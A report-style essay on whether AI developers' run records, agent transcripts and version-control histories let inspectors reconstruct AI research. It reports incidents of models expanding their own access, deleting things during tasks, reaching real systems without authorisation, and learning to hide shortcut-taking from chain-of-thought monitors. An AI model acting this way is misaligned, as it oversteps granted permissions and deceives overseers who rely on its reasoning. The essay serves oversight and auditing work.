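Leading companies now disclose less about how they train their models, though they still change their training plans partway through. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described adding several training environments (sets of tasks with a way of scoring them) after trying the model out internally. Staff had seen the model do things such as expand its own access and delete things during a task, and the new environments penalised this. The published version of that part of the report omits some details to protect intellectual property, so a record of them exists but outsiders cannot read it.

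Webull, a trading platform that carries financial news, summarised a later case from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. A bug in the training data taught another model, Mythos 5, to carry out some undesirable behaviours instead of flagging them. Anthropic caught and fixed the bug during training. A record of only the corrected data would omit what the model had already learned from the faulty version.

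### Graders that could see the reasoning

In 2026 three companies disclosed mistakes in the same setting, which determines whether the grader sees a model's reasoning. Many current models write out this reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer, and people who monitor the models read it for signs of bad behaviour. Companies generally try to keep it from the grader, because a model that loses points for mentioning bad behaviour in its reasoning may learn to leave it out of the reasoning without changing what it does. The setting may be a single option or line of code in the program that assembles the grader's input.

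According to the April report, "a technical error" at Anthropic gave reward code access to the written reasoning in about 8% of the episodes (attempts at a task) in Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning. The error affected graphical interface tasks, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic was uncertain how much the error had changed the way the final model reasons.

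Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points to an earlier error of this kind, which exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Redwood, an AI safety research group, guessed that many teams had been building training environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake. According to Webull, Anthropic estimated in its August report that reasoning had leaked into the reward in at least 2.7% of episodes for two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company was adding controls to bring this below 0.1%.

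OpenAI's account is the most informative about how such errors are found. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how OpenAI built a system to detect this kind of error automatically and ran it on earlier training runs, which was possible only because data from those runs still existed. The scan found that some of the language models used as graders had been able to read the reasoning of the models being trained. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. In its earlier piece on Anthropic, Redwood Research had applauded OpenAI for apparently avoiding this problem.

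OpenAI also used its records to estimate the damage. It compared scores from graders that could see the reasoning with scores from graders that could not, and repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant. It concluded that the error was unlikely to have had much effect. Redwood Research mostly agreed, but thought the tests could have missed rare effects, such as a model learning to leave out an occasional mention of a harmful goal.

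On October 13, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts are ways to get a high score without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, which *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes at length. During training, vocabulary associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

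Google used a small existing run that was not part of any production model and had not been set up to study this question. Google could make the comparison only because it still had usable data on the reasoning and solutions from different stages of training.

The faulty settings in these cases may have been in the companies' repositories all along, in code that several people had read and approved. Such a mistake can go unnoticed for months even when the commit history is complete, because a reader has to realise what one line will do when it runs with a particular set of environments. Data from the run can make the mistake much easier to see.

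Redwood Research suggested looking at 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received. If 8% of all examples contain reasoning that should not be there, the chance that all 100 look clean is 0.92 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 4,000, so someone who knew what to look for would almost certainly have caught the main Anthropic error. The check would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the earlier error, which affected fewer than 0.01% of examples. Redwood also proposed an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in stored attempts, scores them again and checks whether the score changes by more than it would by chance.

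For both checks, the company has to keep the grader's input as well as the transcript of what the model wrote. The transcript alone will not expose the error, because it includes the reasoning whether or not the grader saw it. The automatic test also requires a working copy of the grader.

Evaluation runs also have launch settings, and another company may control them. Anthropic reported on July 30, 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in a third party's evaluation environment. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report by the blogger thezvi, criticises the company for noticing the problem only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past activity. It puts the number of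 times a model had unintended internet access at 141,006. If the faulty setting was in the third party's files, an inspector could have read all of Anthropic's code without finding it.

### What a good run record captures

A run record should let someone else work out exactly what ran. For run B in the example above, software could build one in this order:

1. When the researcher submits the job, save the job script and the command she typed. She may edit the script for her next experiment a minute later.
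2. When the job starts, save the ID of the commit in the working copy it is using, along with the account that launched it.
3. Compare the working copy with that commit and save the difference as a patch, a text file of added and removed lines that someone can later reapply. Copy any untracked files that the program needs.
4. After the program has merged its defaults, environment variables and overrides, save the final value of every setting. For run B these include the learning rate of 0.00003, the 70% share of bug reports and the penalty of 0.2, and also the random seed and all the defaults that nobody touched.
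5. Identify the software image, the packaged set of programs and libraries in which the job runs. The safest identifier is a hash of the image's contents, because a name such as `training:latest` may refer to a different image next week.
6. Identify the data in the same way, by a hash or by a version number that nobody will reuse. The grader's prompt and the model behind it need identifiers too.
7. During the run, log each restart and each change of settings with its step number. At the end, save the results or the error that stopped the run.

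With all this, an inspector could retrieve the commit, apply the patch, load the image and data, and start the program with the original settings. The new model might still differ slightly by chance, but the inspector would know what the researchers had tried.

The record is less reliable for identifying who did the work. If an AI agent launches jobs through an engineer's account, the record will show the engineer's account name. Giving each agent its own account would be an easy fix, but only a transcript could show whether the agent thought of the experiment or was following a person's instructions.

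### What common tools store

Few researchers write down all these settings by hand. MLflow, an open-source program, and Weights and Biases, a commercial service, record experiments from within the training script. Slurm is a scheduler that many computing clusters use to queue jobs and assign them to machines. The three tools record different settings by default, and some of their most useful features have to be turned on.

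| Item | MLflow | Weights and Biases | Slurm, with its accounting database set up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit ID | Yes, for a script in a git repository, but not for a notebook | Yes, for code in a git repository | No |
| Uncommitted changes | No, unless the script saves them | A patch, once code saving is on | No |
| Settings | Those that the script logs, or that automatic logging collects from supported libraries | Those that the script passes on, plus the command-line arguments | Those in the submission command; environment variables only if an administrator turns this on |
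| Software | A list of required packages, when the script saves a model | A list of installed Python packages | No |
| Data | Only if the script or automatic logging registers a dataset | Only if the script registers a dataset | No |
| Job script | No, only the name of the program | No | The submission command by default; the script itself only if an administrator turns this on |

With default settings, the record of run B would be incomplete. MLflow would store the commit ID, but not the learning rate unless the script logged it. Weights and Biases would record the learning rate because it was on the command line. The 70% share of bug reports was set in the job script, which Slurm does not keep by default. All three tools could miss the length penalty, which was set in an environment variable. Ten extra lines of code in the training program would capture all these values, so the gap comes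 more from habit than from technical difficulty. Defaults also change between versions, and large AI companies may use their own systems, so an inspector would have to ask how a particular installation was set up.

Experiment trackers record only the runs that call them, and a researcher can switch tracking off for a quick test or never add it to a scratch script. The job scheduler Slurm records each job's user, start and end times, and machines in its accounting database, whether or not the script uses a tracker. An inspector could compare that database with the tracker's records and ask about any large job that has no matching run. The match will never be perfect, because a researcher can reserve eight chips for a day and try forty things by hand, all of which can appear in Slurm's database as one job.

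### Where run records fail

A patch made with the usual command, `git diff HEAD`, leaves out files that git doesn't track. Suppose the researcher behind run B writes a new scoring function in `reward_short.py`, never adds the file to git, and edits the main program to use it. The patch will show the new line `import reward_short` but not the function itself. If the main program was already written to load whichever scoring file the settings name, there will be no patch at all. A tool can list untracked files and copy them, but it needs a size limit or a filter, since the same folder may contain hundreds of gigabytes of old checkpoints.

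A patch saved at submission can also fail to match the code that runs. Slurm copies the job script at submission, but the job doesn't read the Python files that the script calls until it starts. If the researcher edits those files during a six-hour wait in the queue, the job runs the edited version. Saving the patch when the job starts solves this, as does giving each job its own frozen copy of the code.

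An interactive session is harder to record. The tracking program typically records the commit and any patch only when the session begins. The researcher may then redefine a function or change the learning rate in memory and continue training the same model. Python also keeps using the version of a file that it first loaded, unless someone tells it to reload, so even a patch saved later in the session may not match the code in memory. A log of each command as the researcher runs it helps, like those kept by the notebook tools in the previous section.

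Data can also change while its path stays the same. If run B's settings point to `/data/bug_reports/current` and a colleague removes duplicates from that folder a week later, the run's record will not show the change. A hash recorded at launch would reveal it, but the company can recover the original data only if it kept the earlier version. Keeping every version of a dataset of many terabytes is expensive unless the storage system saves only the differences.

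Hashing a very large dataset takes time, so tools sometimes hash only part of it. For tables in pandas, a standard Python library, MLflow has hashed only the first 10,000 rows, the number of rows and the column names. If someone corrects a label in row 50,000, the hash stays the same.

If a run uses a shared service as its grader, another team can change the grader partway through the run by replacing the model or rewording the prompt behind an address such as `grader-prod`. The run's own settings would not change. To reconstruct the reward, an inspector would need the other team's deployment log, and the timestamps in both the log and the run's records would have to be precise enough to show which version of the grader scored each answer.

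## Experiments in agents' temporary sandboxes

When an AI agent runs experiments, even its working files may last only a few hours. Companies often run agents in sandboxes, so that a mistake cannot damage anything outside, and delete each sandbox when its task ends. The agent may have tried dozens of changes there and exported only one.

But an agent's commands, and the results it reads, pass through a program that can log them. The transcript may therefore contain failures and reasons that a human researcher would never have written down. An inspector's ability to use the transcript depends on who keeps it and for how long.

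### From creation to deletion

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to make a training program use less memory. A service starts a sandbox, copies the repository's latest commit into it, and passes the request to the agent. The agent tests five ideas, each in a short run. Two runs crash, two save hardly any memory, and the fifth works. The agent exports a 40-line patch with a summary, the engineer merges the patch as one commit, and the service deletes the sandbox.

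| Step | What it produces | Who may hold a copy after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | A copy of the code, the engineer's request, the software image | The company has the starting commit; the sandbox service may have logged the request and the image |
| Edits | Changed files, perhaps some local commits | Nobody, except for what the transcript quotes |
| Test runs | Scores, error messages, partly trained models | The computing cluster's operators, if the agent sent jobs there; otherwise only what the transcript quotes |
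| Exchanges with the model | Prompts, replies and commands | The engineer or the sandbox service, as a transcript; the model's provider, in its own logs |
| Export | The patch and the summary | The company, in its repository and code-review system |

The four rejected ideas are recorded only in the transcript, and the code-review system may have no trace of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives sample code for a similar arrangement, in which a nightly program hands each outstanding issue to a separate agent with its own isolated working copy and a limit of 20 steps. A second agent reviews the patch only if the first agent succeeded, so failed attempts never reach review.

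Some agents export more than a patch from their sandboxes. The programmer Simon Willison described a project in which Claude ran 90 experiments to make a large language model run efficiently on limited memory. The project published the resulting code and a paper that Claude mostly wrote. The paper is useful, but the agent chose what to include from the 90 experiments.

It is better to keep the main records outside the sandbox from the start. *Athanor* (2026) describes a system for research on post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on general text into a useful assistant. The agent decides which experiments to run, and separate software runs the jobs, stores the checkpoints and scores the results. The software also keeps a journal with a line for every accepted request, a record of which checkpoint came from which, and the full text of every agent session. The journal would presumably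 omit a small calculation that the agent does in its own workspace, but the session text should include it.

Default settings often determine how long such records last. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code stored transcripts on the user's machine and deleted them after 30 days without activity, unless the user chose another period. When OpenAI's Codex ran a task in the cloud, it kept the state of the environment for up to 12 hours so that follow-up requests would start faster. These defaults may have changed since, and an AI company can set any period for its own research. But if a company kept the 30-day limit, an inspector who visited every six months would find about five sixths of the period's transcripts gone. If Claude Code runs inside a sandbox, its transcript disappears with the sandbox unless someone copies it out.

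### Commits that the agent takes back

The best-known public example of an agent experimenting by itself is *autoresearch*, which Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released in March 2026. A person writes instructions in a text file and leaves an agent to improve the training of a small language model overnight. The agent edits only `train.py`, which contains the model, the training method and the settings. Each experiment trains the model for exactly five minutes, so the agent can run about 12 an hour, or about 100 while the person sleeps. The score measures how well the model predicts text held back from training, and a lower score is better.

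The agent's instructions, as they appear in a version of *autoresearch* adapted for Apple computers, set out this loop:

1. Edit `train.py` and commit the change.
2. Train for five minutes, sending the program's output to a file called `run.log`.
3. Add a row to a table, `results.tsv`, with the commit's ID, the score, the memory used, a status (keep, discard or crash) and a short description of the idea. Do not commit this file.
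4. If the change is worth keeping, leave the commit on the branch and build on it. If not, use `git reset` to go back to where the branch was before.

The sample table in the instructions lists four runs. The unmodified program scores 1.859, and a higher learning rate improves this to 1.840. A different activation function worsens the score to 1.870, and doubling the model's width makes the program run out of memory. After the agent undid the last two changes, the branch would contain only the original program and the new learning rate. Anyone looking for the failures would need the one file that the instructions keep out of git.

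If the table were tracked, it would lose its newest row each time the agent discarded an attempt, because the reset that restores the old `train.py` also restores every other tracked file. Leaving it untracked avoids this, but then the table has no history and isn't uploaded with the branch. Starting another session in the same folder could also overwrite it, because the instructions begin by creating a table with only a header row. `run.log` lasts only until the next experiment, which replaces its contents.

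*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) adapts the loop to medical AI. It gives each run its own log, but the agent must delete the checkpoints of any run that does worse. Anyone who later questions a model's rejection would have to retrain the model.

The rejected code usually lasts longer. `git reset` only moves the branch back to an earlier commit, so the rejected commit stays recoverable through the reflog. By default, git keeps reflog entries for such commits for 30 days, after which a clean-up can delete the commits. Until then, someone with access to the machine can look up the commit's ID in `results.tsv` and recover the exact code.

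The shared repository never receives these commits, because uploading a branch sends only the commits that the branch still leads to. The 30 days don't help if the whole sandbox lasts only one night. The commits are more likely to survive when the agent works in a git worktree, an extra working folder that shares one store of commits with the main copy. If the folder is deleted, the commits stay in the shared store until a clean-up removes them, though finding them may take some skill.

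The table works better as an index than as proof because it lists only the first seven characters of each commit's ID. Seven characters allow about 268 million combinations, few enough for a computer to construct a false commit with a matching ID. Recording all 40 characters would make this far harder and take no extra work.

### Seven hundred experiments, one commit

In one of Karpathy's own runs, the agent kept 15 of 83 experiments, according to a project chart reproduced in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* by the investor Garry Tan. Tan also reported a larger run on eight H100 chips, with 276 experiments and 29 kept improvements. That count appears to come from a post by Karpathy, whom Tan quotes as adding, "I'll just leave this running for a while." According to VentureBeat, another of Karpathy's runs completed 126 experiments in one night and lowered the score from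 0.9979 to 0.9697.

Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. That is a success rate of about 3%, compared with about 11% in the run of 276 experiments. The two figures may come from different stages of the same work, and Karpathy may have later dropped some of the kept changes because they did not hold up.

Fortune reported that the 20 improvements together made training a larger model 11% faster. Karpathy also maintains nanochat, a public project for training small chatbots cheaply, whose *Leaderboard* lists the fastest times to match GPT-2. On March 9, 2026, a single commit cut the record from 2.02 hours to 1.80, also an 11% reduction. According to the leaderboard, all the improvements in this commit came from autonomous research by a private version of autoresearch on a smaller model.

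These are very probably the same 20 changes. If so, about 700 experiments by an AI agent reached the public repository as one commit. Readers know that an agent did the research because Karpathy chose to say so in the project's notes. If a company merged such a commit without a similar note, an inspector would see the improved training code but have no reason to suspect that it came from about 700 experiments.

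### A ledger the agent does not control

In autoresearch, the agent fills in its own table, so a trial is recorded only if the agent follows instructions. Wong gave this job to a separate control program, which writes a marker file before each trial. When the trial ends, the program adds one record to a ledger and deletes the marker. The record holds the proposal and its rationale, the score, the decision, the type of failure, if any, and references to the patch and the program's output. If the process crashes during a trial, the marker remains, and no new trial can begin until the ledger has a record of the crash.

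Wong used this procedure for 1,445 trials on six tasks, which ranged from simple classifiers to a language-model task adapted from autoresearch. The design ensured that every trial was recorded. Of the 547 failed trials, 242 hit errors while the code was running, 220 were proposals that failed a check before running, and 85 had invalid settings. A loop without these safeguards could easily have lost records of all three kinds of failure.

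The earlier figure of 43 missing attempts out of 50 comes from a comparison in which Wong turned the safeguards off. The ledger missed 13 of 20 trials on a task using a bank's marketing data and all 30 on the language-model task. A separate log recorded how many trials had run.

The missing trials were exactly the failed ones. Wong chose the two tasks to span different failure rates and warns that the combined figure is not a typical loss rate. On another of the six tasks, classifying signals from a scientific detector, only about 5% of trials failed, so the same flaw would have lost only those trials. A loop that kept only improvements would lose far more on most tasks.

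A complete ledger may still refer to evidence that no longer exists. Each of Wong's records has five identifiers that link the proposal, patch, run, score and decision. The program computes all five from the trial's own ID, so a record can contain them all even if nobody still has the patch. Each record also contains a hash of the patch, which an inspector who obtained the file could use to verify it.

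Hashes of the training file also showed that some campaigns had started from the previous campaign's final code, when all should have started from the original. Wong therefore could not treat one set of results as an independent repetition. Neither the scores alone nor the agent's reasons for its proposals would have revealed the mistake.

### Histories that only grow

Git can also preserve failures if the agent never removes a commit. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (Cadet, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a version of autoresearch that commits every attempt to an append-only branch, where commits are added but never removed. An agent on such a branch can return to better code by restoring it in a new commit, which leaves the failed one in place. More commonly, a system keeps the failures in a separate file. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model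 Agent* (2026), only accepted ideas get commits, and a research log covers the rest.

The largest append-only history among these examples comes from the chip company NVIDIA. In *Agora* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), 13 agents spent nearly 12 days on the shared problem of setting up a new language model using 141 existing models but no training data. Nobody assigned tasks. The agents published each contribution, including failed results, untested hypotheses and checks of other agents' claims, as a commit linked to the work it built on. The final history had 1,703 commits, and the best method had 145 commits in its ancestry, from 15 accounts.

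Agora also has a searchable index of the commits, which is easier to read than the git history but less reliable. After the run, the index was missing 45 commits and one of its records had been edited. An inspector should therefore ask for the git history, from which the operators can rebuild the index.

The history is complete only for work that the agents published. Each agent ran its experiments locally and then decided what to contribute. Append-only storage prevents anyone from quietly removing a published failure, but an agent could still leave a failure unpublished. Each agent published an average of about 11 contributions a day, not all of them experiments, so the agents may have made many more attempts locally.

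Another option is to keep each agent's entire repository. *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) turned 1,000 research papers into tasks where an agent tries to improve on the paper's method. It preserved each attempt as a repository with the full sequence of the agent's actions. Attempts averaged 25 experiments and 35 commits, a much fuller history than the single merged commit in nanochat.

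Lu and colleagues released 6,400 hours of these traces as a dataset. AI companies that want to train models to do research have a similar reason to save their own agents' failures, whatever the law requires. Storage costs and the risk of leaks are reasons not to. A company can also keep data for training without organising it so that an outsider could follow a particular project.

### Programs that live in a database

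In evolutionary program search, most candidate programs never enter a repository at all. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are the best-known systems. They begin with a program that solves a problem badly and a way of scoring solutions automatically. The system then repeats a cycle:

1. Choose one or more earlier programs from a database, with a preference for good ones.
2. Ask a language model to write an improved version.
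3. Run the new program and score it.
4. If it is valid, add it to the database, where later rounds can build on it.

After thousands of rounds, a person may commit the best program to a codebase. The commit contains none of its ancestors, although the program might combine ideas from dozens of them. An inspector who searched only code repositories could miss nearly all the programs the system wrote.

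The database is also an incomplete history. FunSearch divides its programs into groups, or "islands", so that one early success does not take over the search, and it periodically empties the weaker islands and restarts them with programs from the stronger ones. AlphaEvolve combines islands with a method called MAP-Elites, which in its usual form keeps only the best program found so far in each of many categories. Both designs are good for finding solutions, but a company that needed a complete record would have to log every candidate separately.

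Cadet and colleagues show how useful such a log can be. They studied AFlow, which searches for workflows, or programs that coordinate several calls to language models. AFlow's search is branching rather than evolutionary, but it raises the same problem. According to their paper, AFlow and similar optimisers discard more than 95% of the workflows they evaluate and return only the best. Cadet and colleagues saved all 20 workflows from each of 1,701 searches, and had 28,568 left after removing broken programs and four puzzles that nothing could solve.

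Comparing designs required the saved failures as well as the winners. For example, across the puzzles in the final test, workflows in which agents took turns writing in a shared document scored a median of 0.135 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than workflows without one. By the first section's definition, a discarded program is consequential if such a finding changes what a team builds next.

### Whether transcripts are better evidence than commits

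A transcript is better evidence than a commit of whether people or AI did the research. Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, used one to reconstruct how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol derived new theorems about language models. They published the session record, which identifies the model and covers about 9.5 hours of work in a Codex sandbox. After the initial prompt, no human gave the agent any input until it returned its answer. The answer file contains the theorems and proofs, but a reader with only that file could not tell how much of the reasoning came from the agent.

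Their case also shows how a genuine transcript can give an incomplete picture. The agent had already found the results in an earlier run. For clarity, the paper describes a later run that had no access to the first, and the published record is of the later one. The researchers explain this, but an inspector going through a company's files might find a clean second run and mistake it for the original discovery.

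The session's length is a more ordinary problem. The model could take in about 258,000 tokens at once, and the software compacted the conversation four times, replacing older material with a summary to make room. That suggests one agent's working day ran to something like a million tokens, the length of several novels. Another AI system could do most of the reading, but its review would have the weaknesses that Scher described. Even if the file preserves all the original text, the agent works from the summary after each compaction, so a reader who wants to understand a later decision has to know what the summary left out.

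Transcripts often explain why someone made a change, which commits rarely do, but an agent's stated reasons can be wrong or omit what matters. In the Google training run covered in the previous section, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them more than tripled. Some providers give users only a summary of a model's reasoning, in which case even the full transcript lacks the original reasoning.

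In a more innocent example from Wong's experiments, an AI working on the detector task proposed changes to the batch size, the number of examples the model processes at a time. The edits had no effect because, in the mode Wong was using, the program took this value from an environment variable and ignored the one in `train.py`. A transcript would contain a sensible reason for each edit and a commit would show the changed line, so both would mislead an inspector. The run record described in the previous section would reveal the problem, because it stores the value the program actually used.

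Transcripts are also easy to alter. A transcript is a plain text file and, unlike a commit, normally has no ID that changes with its contents. People can have legitimate reasons to edit one, as when Viswanathan and colleagues anonymised theirs before releasing it. A company could hash each transcript when the session ends and deposit the hash with an outside body, which would let an inspector detect any later edit. If the company had since deleted the transcript, the hash would show that a file had existed, but not what the agent had done.

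## Company code systems that are not git

An inspector who brings software for reading git repositories may find that a company's main code store does not use git. Google and Meta each built their own version control system, and both systems centrally store some unfinished work that git would leave on a researcher's machine. These records are in some ways better than a git history, but an outsider can do little with them without the company's help.

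### Large repositories, with and without git

Google and Meta keep most of their code in a monorepo, a single repository that many projects share. An engineer can then use one commit to change a shared library and every program that uses it.

A monorepo can use git. *GitFarm* (Dwivedi, Hacholli and Bettigole, 2026) describes git monorepos at Uber, one for each of several programming languages and phone operating systems. Copying the Go monorepo takes about 15 minutes and more than 40 gigabytes of disk space. So an inspector who hears that a company has a monorepo can't tell from that alone which version control system it uses.

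Google and Meta built their own systems mainly because their repositories were so large. Git normally copies a repository's whole history to each user's machine. *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository*, a 2016 paper by Google engineers, reports that Google's repository held about a billion files, 35 million commits and 86 terabytes of data in January 2015. The engineers estimated that moving to git would mean splitting the repository into thousands of pieces. Google's Android team does use git, and has more than 800 repositories.

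### Google's Piper

Google's system is called Piper, and its equivalent of a commit is a changelist. Piper adds changelists to the main code in a single sequence. Before a changelist is added, a colleague reviews it in a tool called Critique, which shows how the change developed, and an owner of the affected directory approves it.

Until then, the developer edits files in a workspace. According to the 2016 paper, more than 80% of Piper's users kept their workspaces in a cloud service called CitC. A CitC workspace looks like a copy of the entire codebase but stores only the files that its owner has changed, on average fewer than ten. CitC also saves a snapshot every time someone writes to a file.

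If the researcher who tried learning rates of 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.003 between two commits had used a CitC workspace, its snapshots would contain all three, provided that she saved the file before each experiment. Piper's main history would show only the last. Google's more than 25,000 developers committed about 16,000 changes on a typical workday, or roughly two per developer every three workdays. Most of what they typed between commits was therefore visible only in snapshots.

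Piper also logs who reads and writes each file. Git has no read log, because developers read their own copies. If someone commits sensitive data by mistake, administrators can purge the file and check the log to see who opened it. Every full-time Google engineer could see more than 99% of the files, but Google could restrict the rest, including files with business-critical algorithms. Code for training a leading AI model would be an obvious candidate for restriction.

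The 2016 paper's numbers are old, but the basic design it describes has lasted. *Google Top Internal Dev Tools* (flyingsky, 2026), a blog post by a Google engineer, describes Piper as the company's current system. Engineers use a program called Fig to combine, split and move changelists, so they can tidy their work before review much as git users do. *I see a future in jj* (Klabnik, 2025), a post by an outside developer, reports that a significant group at Google had taken up a newer program, jj, while Piper still stored the code. *Safely repairing broken builds with ML*, a later post from Google Research, reports that Google still took a snapshot at every save.

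### Meta's Sapling

Meta's system, Sapling, began as an extension to Mercurial, another version control program. Meta's *Sapling* (2022) describes a program on each developer's machine and a central server for the monorepo, which had tens of millions of both files and commits. As in git, developers make commits, each identified by a hash. A feature called Commit Cloud uploads each commit to the server as soon as the developer makes it, whereas a git user chooses when to upload.

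Sapling also tracks earlier versions of an amended commit, and lets developers hide a commit and restore it later. If the researcher amended the same commit for each learning rate, Meta should have all three versions. If she only saved the file each time, Sapling would have just the last version, whereas Google would have all three.

When she wants a change in the main code, she submits it for review as a "diff" in a system called Phabricator. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) explains that a diff contains the first version of the change and any later revisions. Phabricator records what the author and reviewers did and when, and whether the diff landed (joined the codebase) or its author abandoned it. An idea that colleagues turned down therefore has a record, unlike many of the abandoned git branches that Bird and colleagues worried about. But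 an idea the researcher dropped because the score fell would probably never reach Phabricator.

Meta's *Branching in a Sapling Monorepo* (2025) confirms that Sapling was still running the monorepo in October 2025.

| | Git | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of history | Commit | Changelist | Commit, which colleagues review as a diff |
| Unfinished work | On the developer's machine | In a cloud workspace, with a snapshot at every save; some developers work locally | On the developer's machine, but each commit goes to the server at once |
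| Abandoned changes | Private log on one machine, until a clean-up | Snapshots, for an unknown period | Hidden commits and abandoned diffs, for an unknown period |
| Access and review logs | No read log; reviews are in a separate service | Reads and writes of each file; reviews in Critique | Reviews in Phabricator; read logs unknown |

### How long the extra records last

Google's 2016 paper and Meta's 2022 post don't give retention periods, which heavily affect how useful the extra records are to an inspector. Google did keep some of its records long enough to train AI models. *Large sequence models for software development activities* (Maniatis and Tarlow, 2023) described a method for training models on the steps of writing software as well as the finished code. Google Research then trained a model to repair programs that fail to build. By combining the snapshots with saved build logs,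 the researchers could tell when a program broke, what error appeared and which edit fixed it. This use gives Google a commercial reason to keep snapshots, as AI companies have with their agents' failed experiments, though it doesn't show that Google keeps everyone's snapshots for years.

Google has also logged work in its code editor in more detail than the snapshots provide. *Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice* (2025) used four weeks of these logs, which recorded actions as small as pressing the Enter key. A separate log held developers' prompts to an AI editing feature and the code it produced. The researchers could assign a source to more than 99% of edits. Such logs would help an inspector determine whether a person or an AI system wrote a line. However, the researchers had to leave out many data points, in some cases because the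 two logs recorded events at different levels of detail.

*Tracybot* (2026) describes a similar tool for git users. It saves a hidden git snapshot each time an AI agent edits the code. When the developer commits, the tool prepares only the snapshots of files in that commit for sharing. Abandoned experiments can remain in the hidden snapshots on the developer's machine. Google's cloud workspaces, by contrast, put the snapshots on the company's servers without anyone having to decide to share them.

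Most of the missing evidence of code edits at Google and Meta therefore exists, but outsiders cannot read it. It could soon be lost if the companies delete old snapshots or hidden commits after a few weeks. An inspector should first ask about retention settings, and ask the company to suspend deletion while they discuss access. Even a complete set of snapshots would omit a learning rate typed on the command line, a prompt in a database, or the score that led someone to drop an idea.

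### Which systems AI developers use

Piper and Sapling are the main systems at two companies that train leading AI models, but those companies may keep some of their research code elsewhere. About 95% of Google's developers used the main repository in 2015, while the Chrome and Android teams used git outside it. flyingsky says some of Google's sister companies may keep their code on GitHub. It is unclear how much of the research code at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, is in Piper. Some of its work may also pass through outside tools, since The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* (2026) cites a Business Insider report that some DeepMind staff may use Anthropic's Claude Code.

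Most of Meta's code is in the monorepo, according to *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), but Meta's AI researchers may work elsewhere. When Meta published its 2025 post, it was still bringing in some teams' git repositories. It planned to link some of them to the monorepo and load their history on request instead of copying it. An inspector who received only the monorepo's own data could then miss the linked history.

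It is unclear which version control systems hold the research code at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic's figures for code "merged into its codebase" are as consistent with other systems as with git. An inspector would have to ask each company specifically about its research teams, which may not use the same system as its product engineers.

### Why tools for git may fail

Software for analysing git histories generally expects a complete local copy, but Sapling downloads almost no history at first and fetches the rest as needed. Dwivedi and colleagues point out that even in git, some commands can fail on a copy with a shortened history, and partial copies often break other tools.

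Piper identifies a version of a file by its location and a revision number. Unlike a git commit's ID, such a number can stay the same when the contents change, so an inspector who suspected tampering would have to rely on Piper's write logs, which the company also controls.

Developers at Meta can copy a directory within the monorepo and work on the copy as if it were a branch. Each commit's metadata records the links between the two directories, but the overall history remains a single line. A program that looked for git branches would find none, even though Meta lists experiments by large groups over several months among the good reasons to use this feature.

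Counting commits by author is also risky, because automated accounts make many of them. According to the 2016 paper, they made about 24,000 of Google's 40,000 commits on a typical workday. Many of these had little to do with AI, so counting them all as AI research would greatly overstate the amount of it. For example, a developer could prepare one huge clean-up, and a tool called Rosie would split it into smaller changes, send them for review and commit them.

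Meta's review system can separate some of these cases. Adams and colleagues describe software that classifies each diff as the work of a person, a bot that applies fixed rules, or a bot that uses a language model. The software had reviewed more than 535,000 diffs and landed over 331,000, some without human review. But a diff classified as human may still contain a lot of AI work. Diffs per developer rose by 51% in a year, and Meta attributed over 80% of the increase to AI agents.

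To find out how much an agent contributed, an inspector would need to connect a diff to the conversation that produced it. *REAP* (2026) describes a system that does this in a large industrial monorepo to build realistic tests for coding agents. The system accepts only conversations it can match one-to-one with a diff that landed, so it leaves out those that produced no landed diff, which an inspector would be least likely to find any other way.

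### Exports, queries and supervised access

The company could export its records in a format that outsiders can read, such as a git repository with the reviews and snapshots in separate files. Meta already exports some of its code publicly. On GitHub, an automated account publishes changes to the code of Meta's source-control software, and the commit messages include an internal review number and the ID of the original commit. Outsiders can see that review D57748496 exists, for example, but can't open it.

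Exports can also leave things out. In the notes to an early public version of the server software, Facebook (now Meta) warned that some functions were missing because its engineers could not easily extract all the surrounding code. In an export for inspectors, the company would choose what to include and how to convert it. It would lose control of the files once it handed them over, which gives it a strong reason to resist exporting valuable training code.

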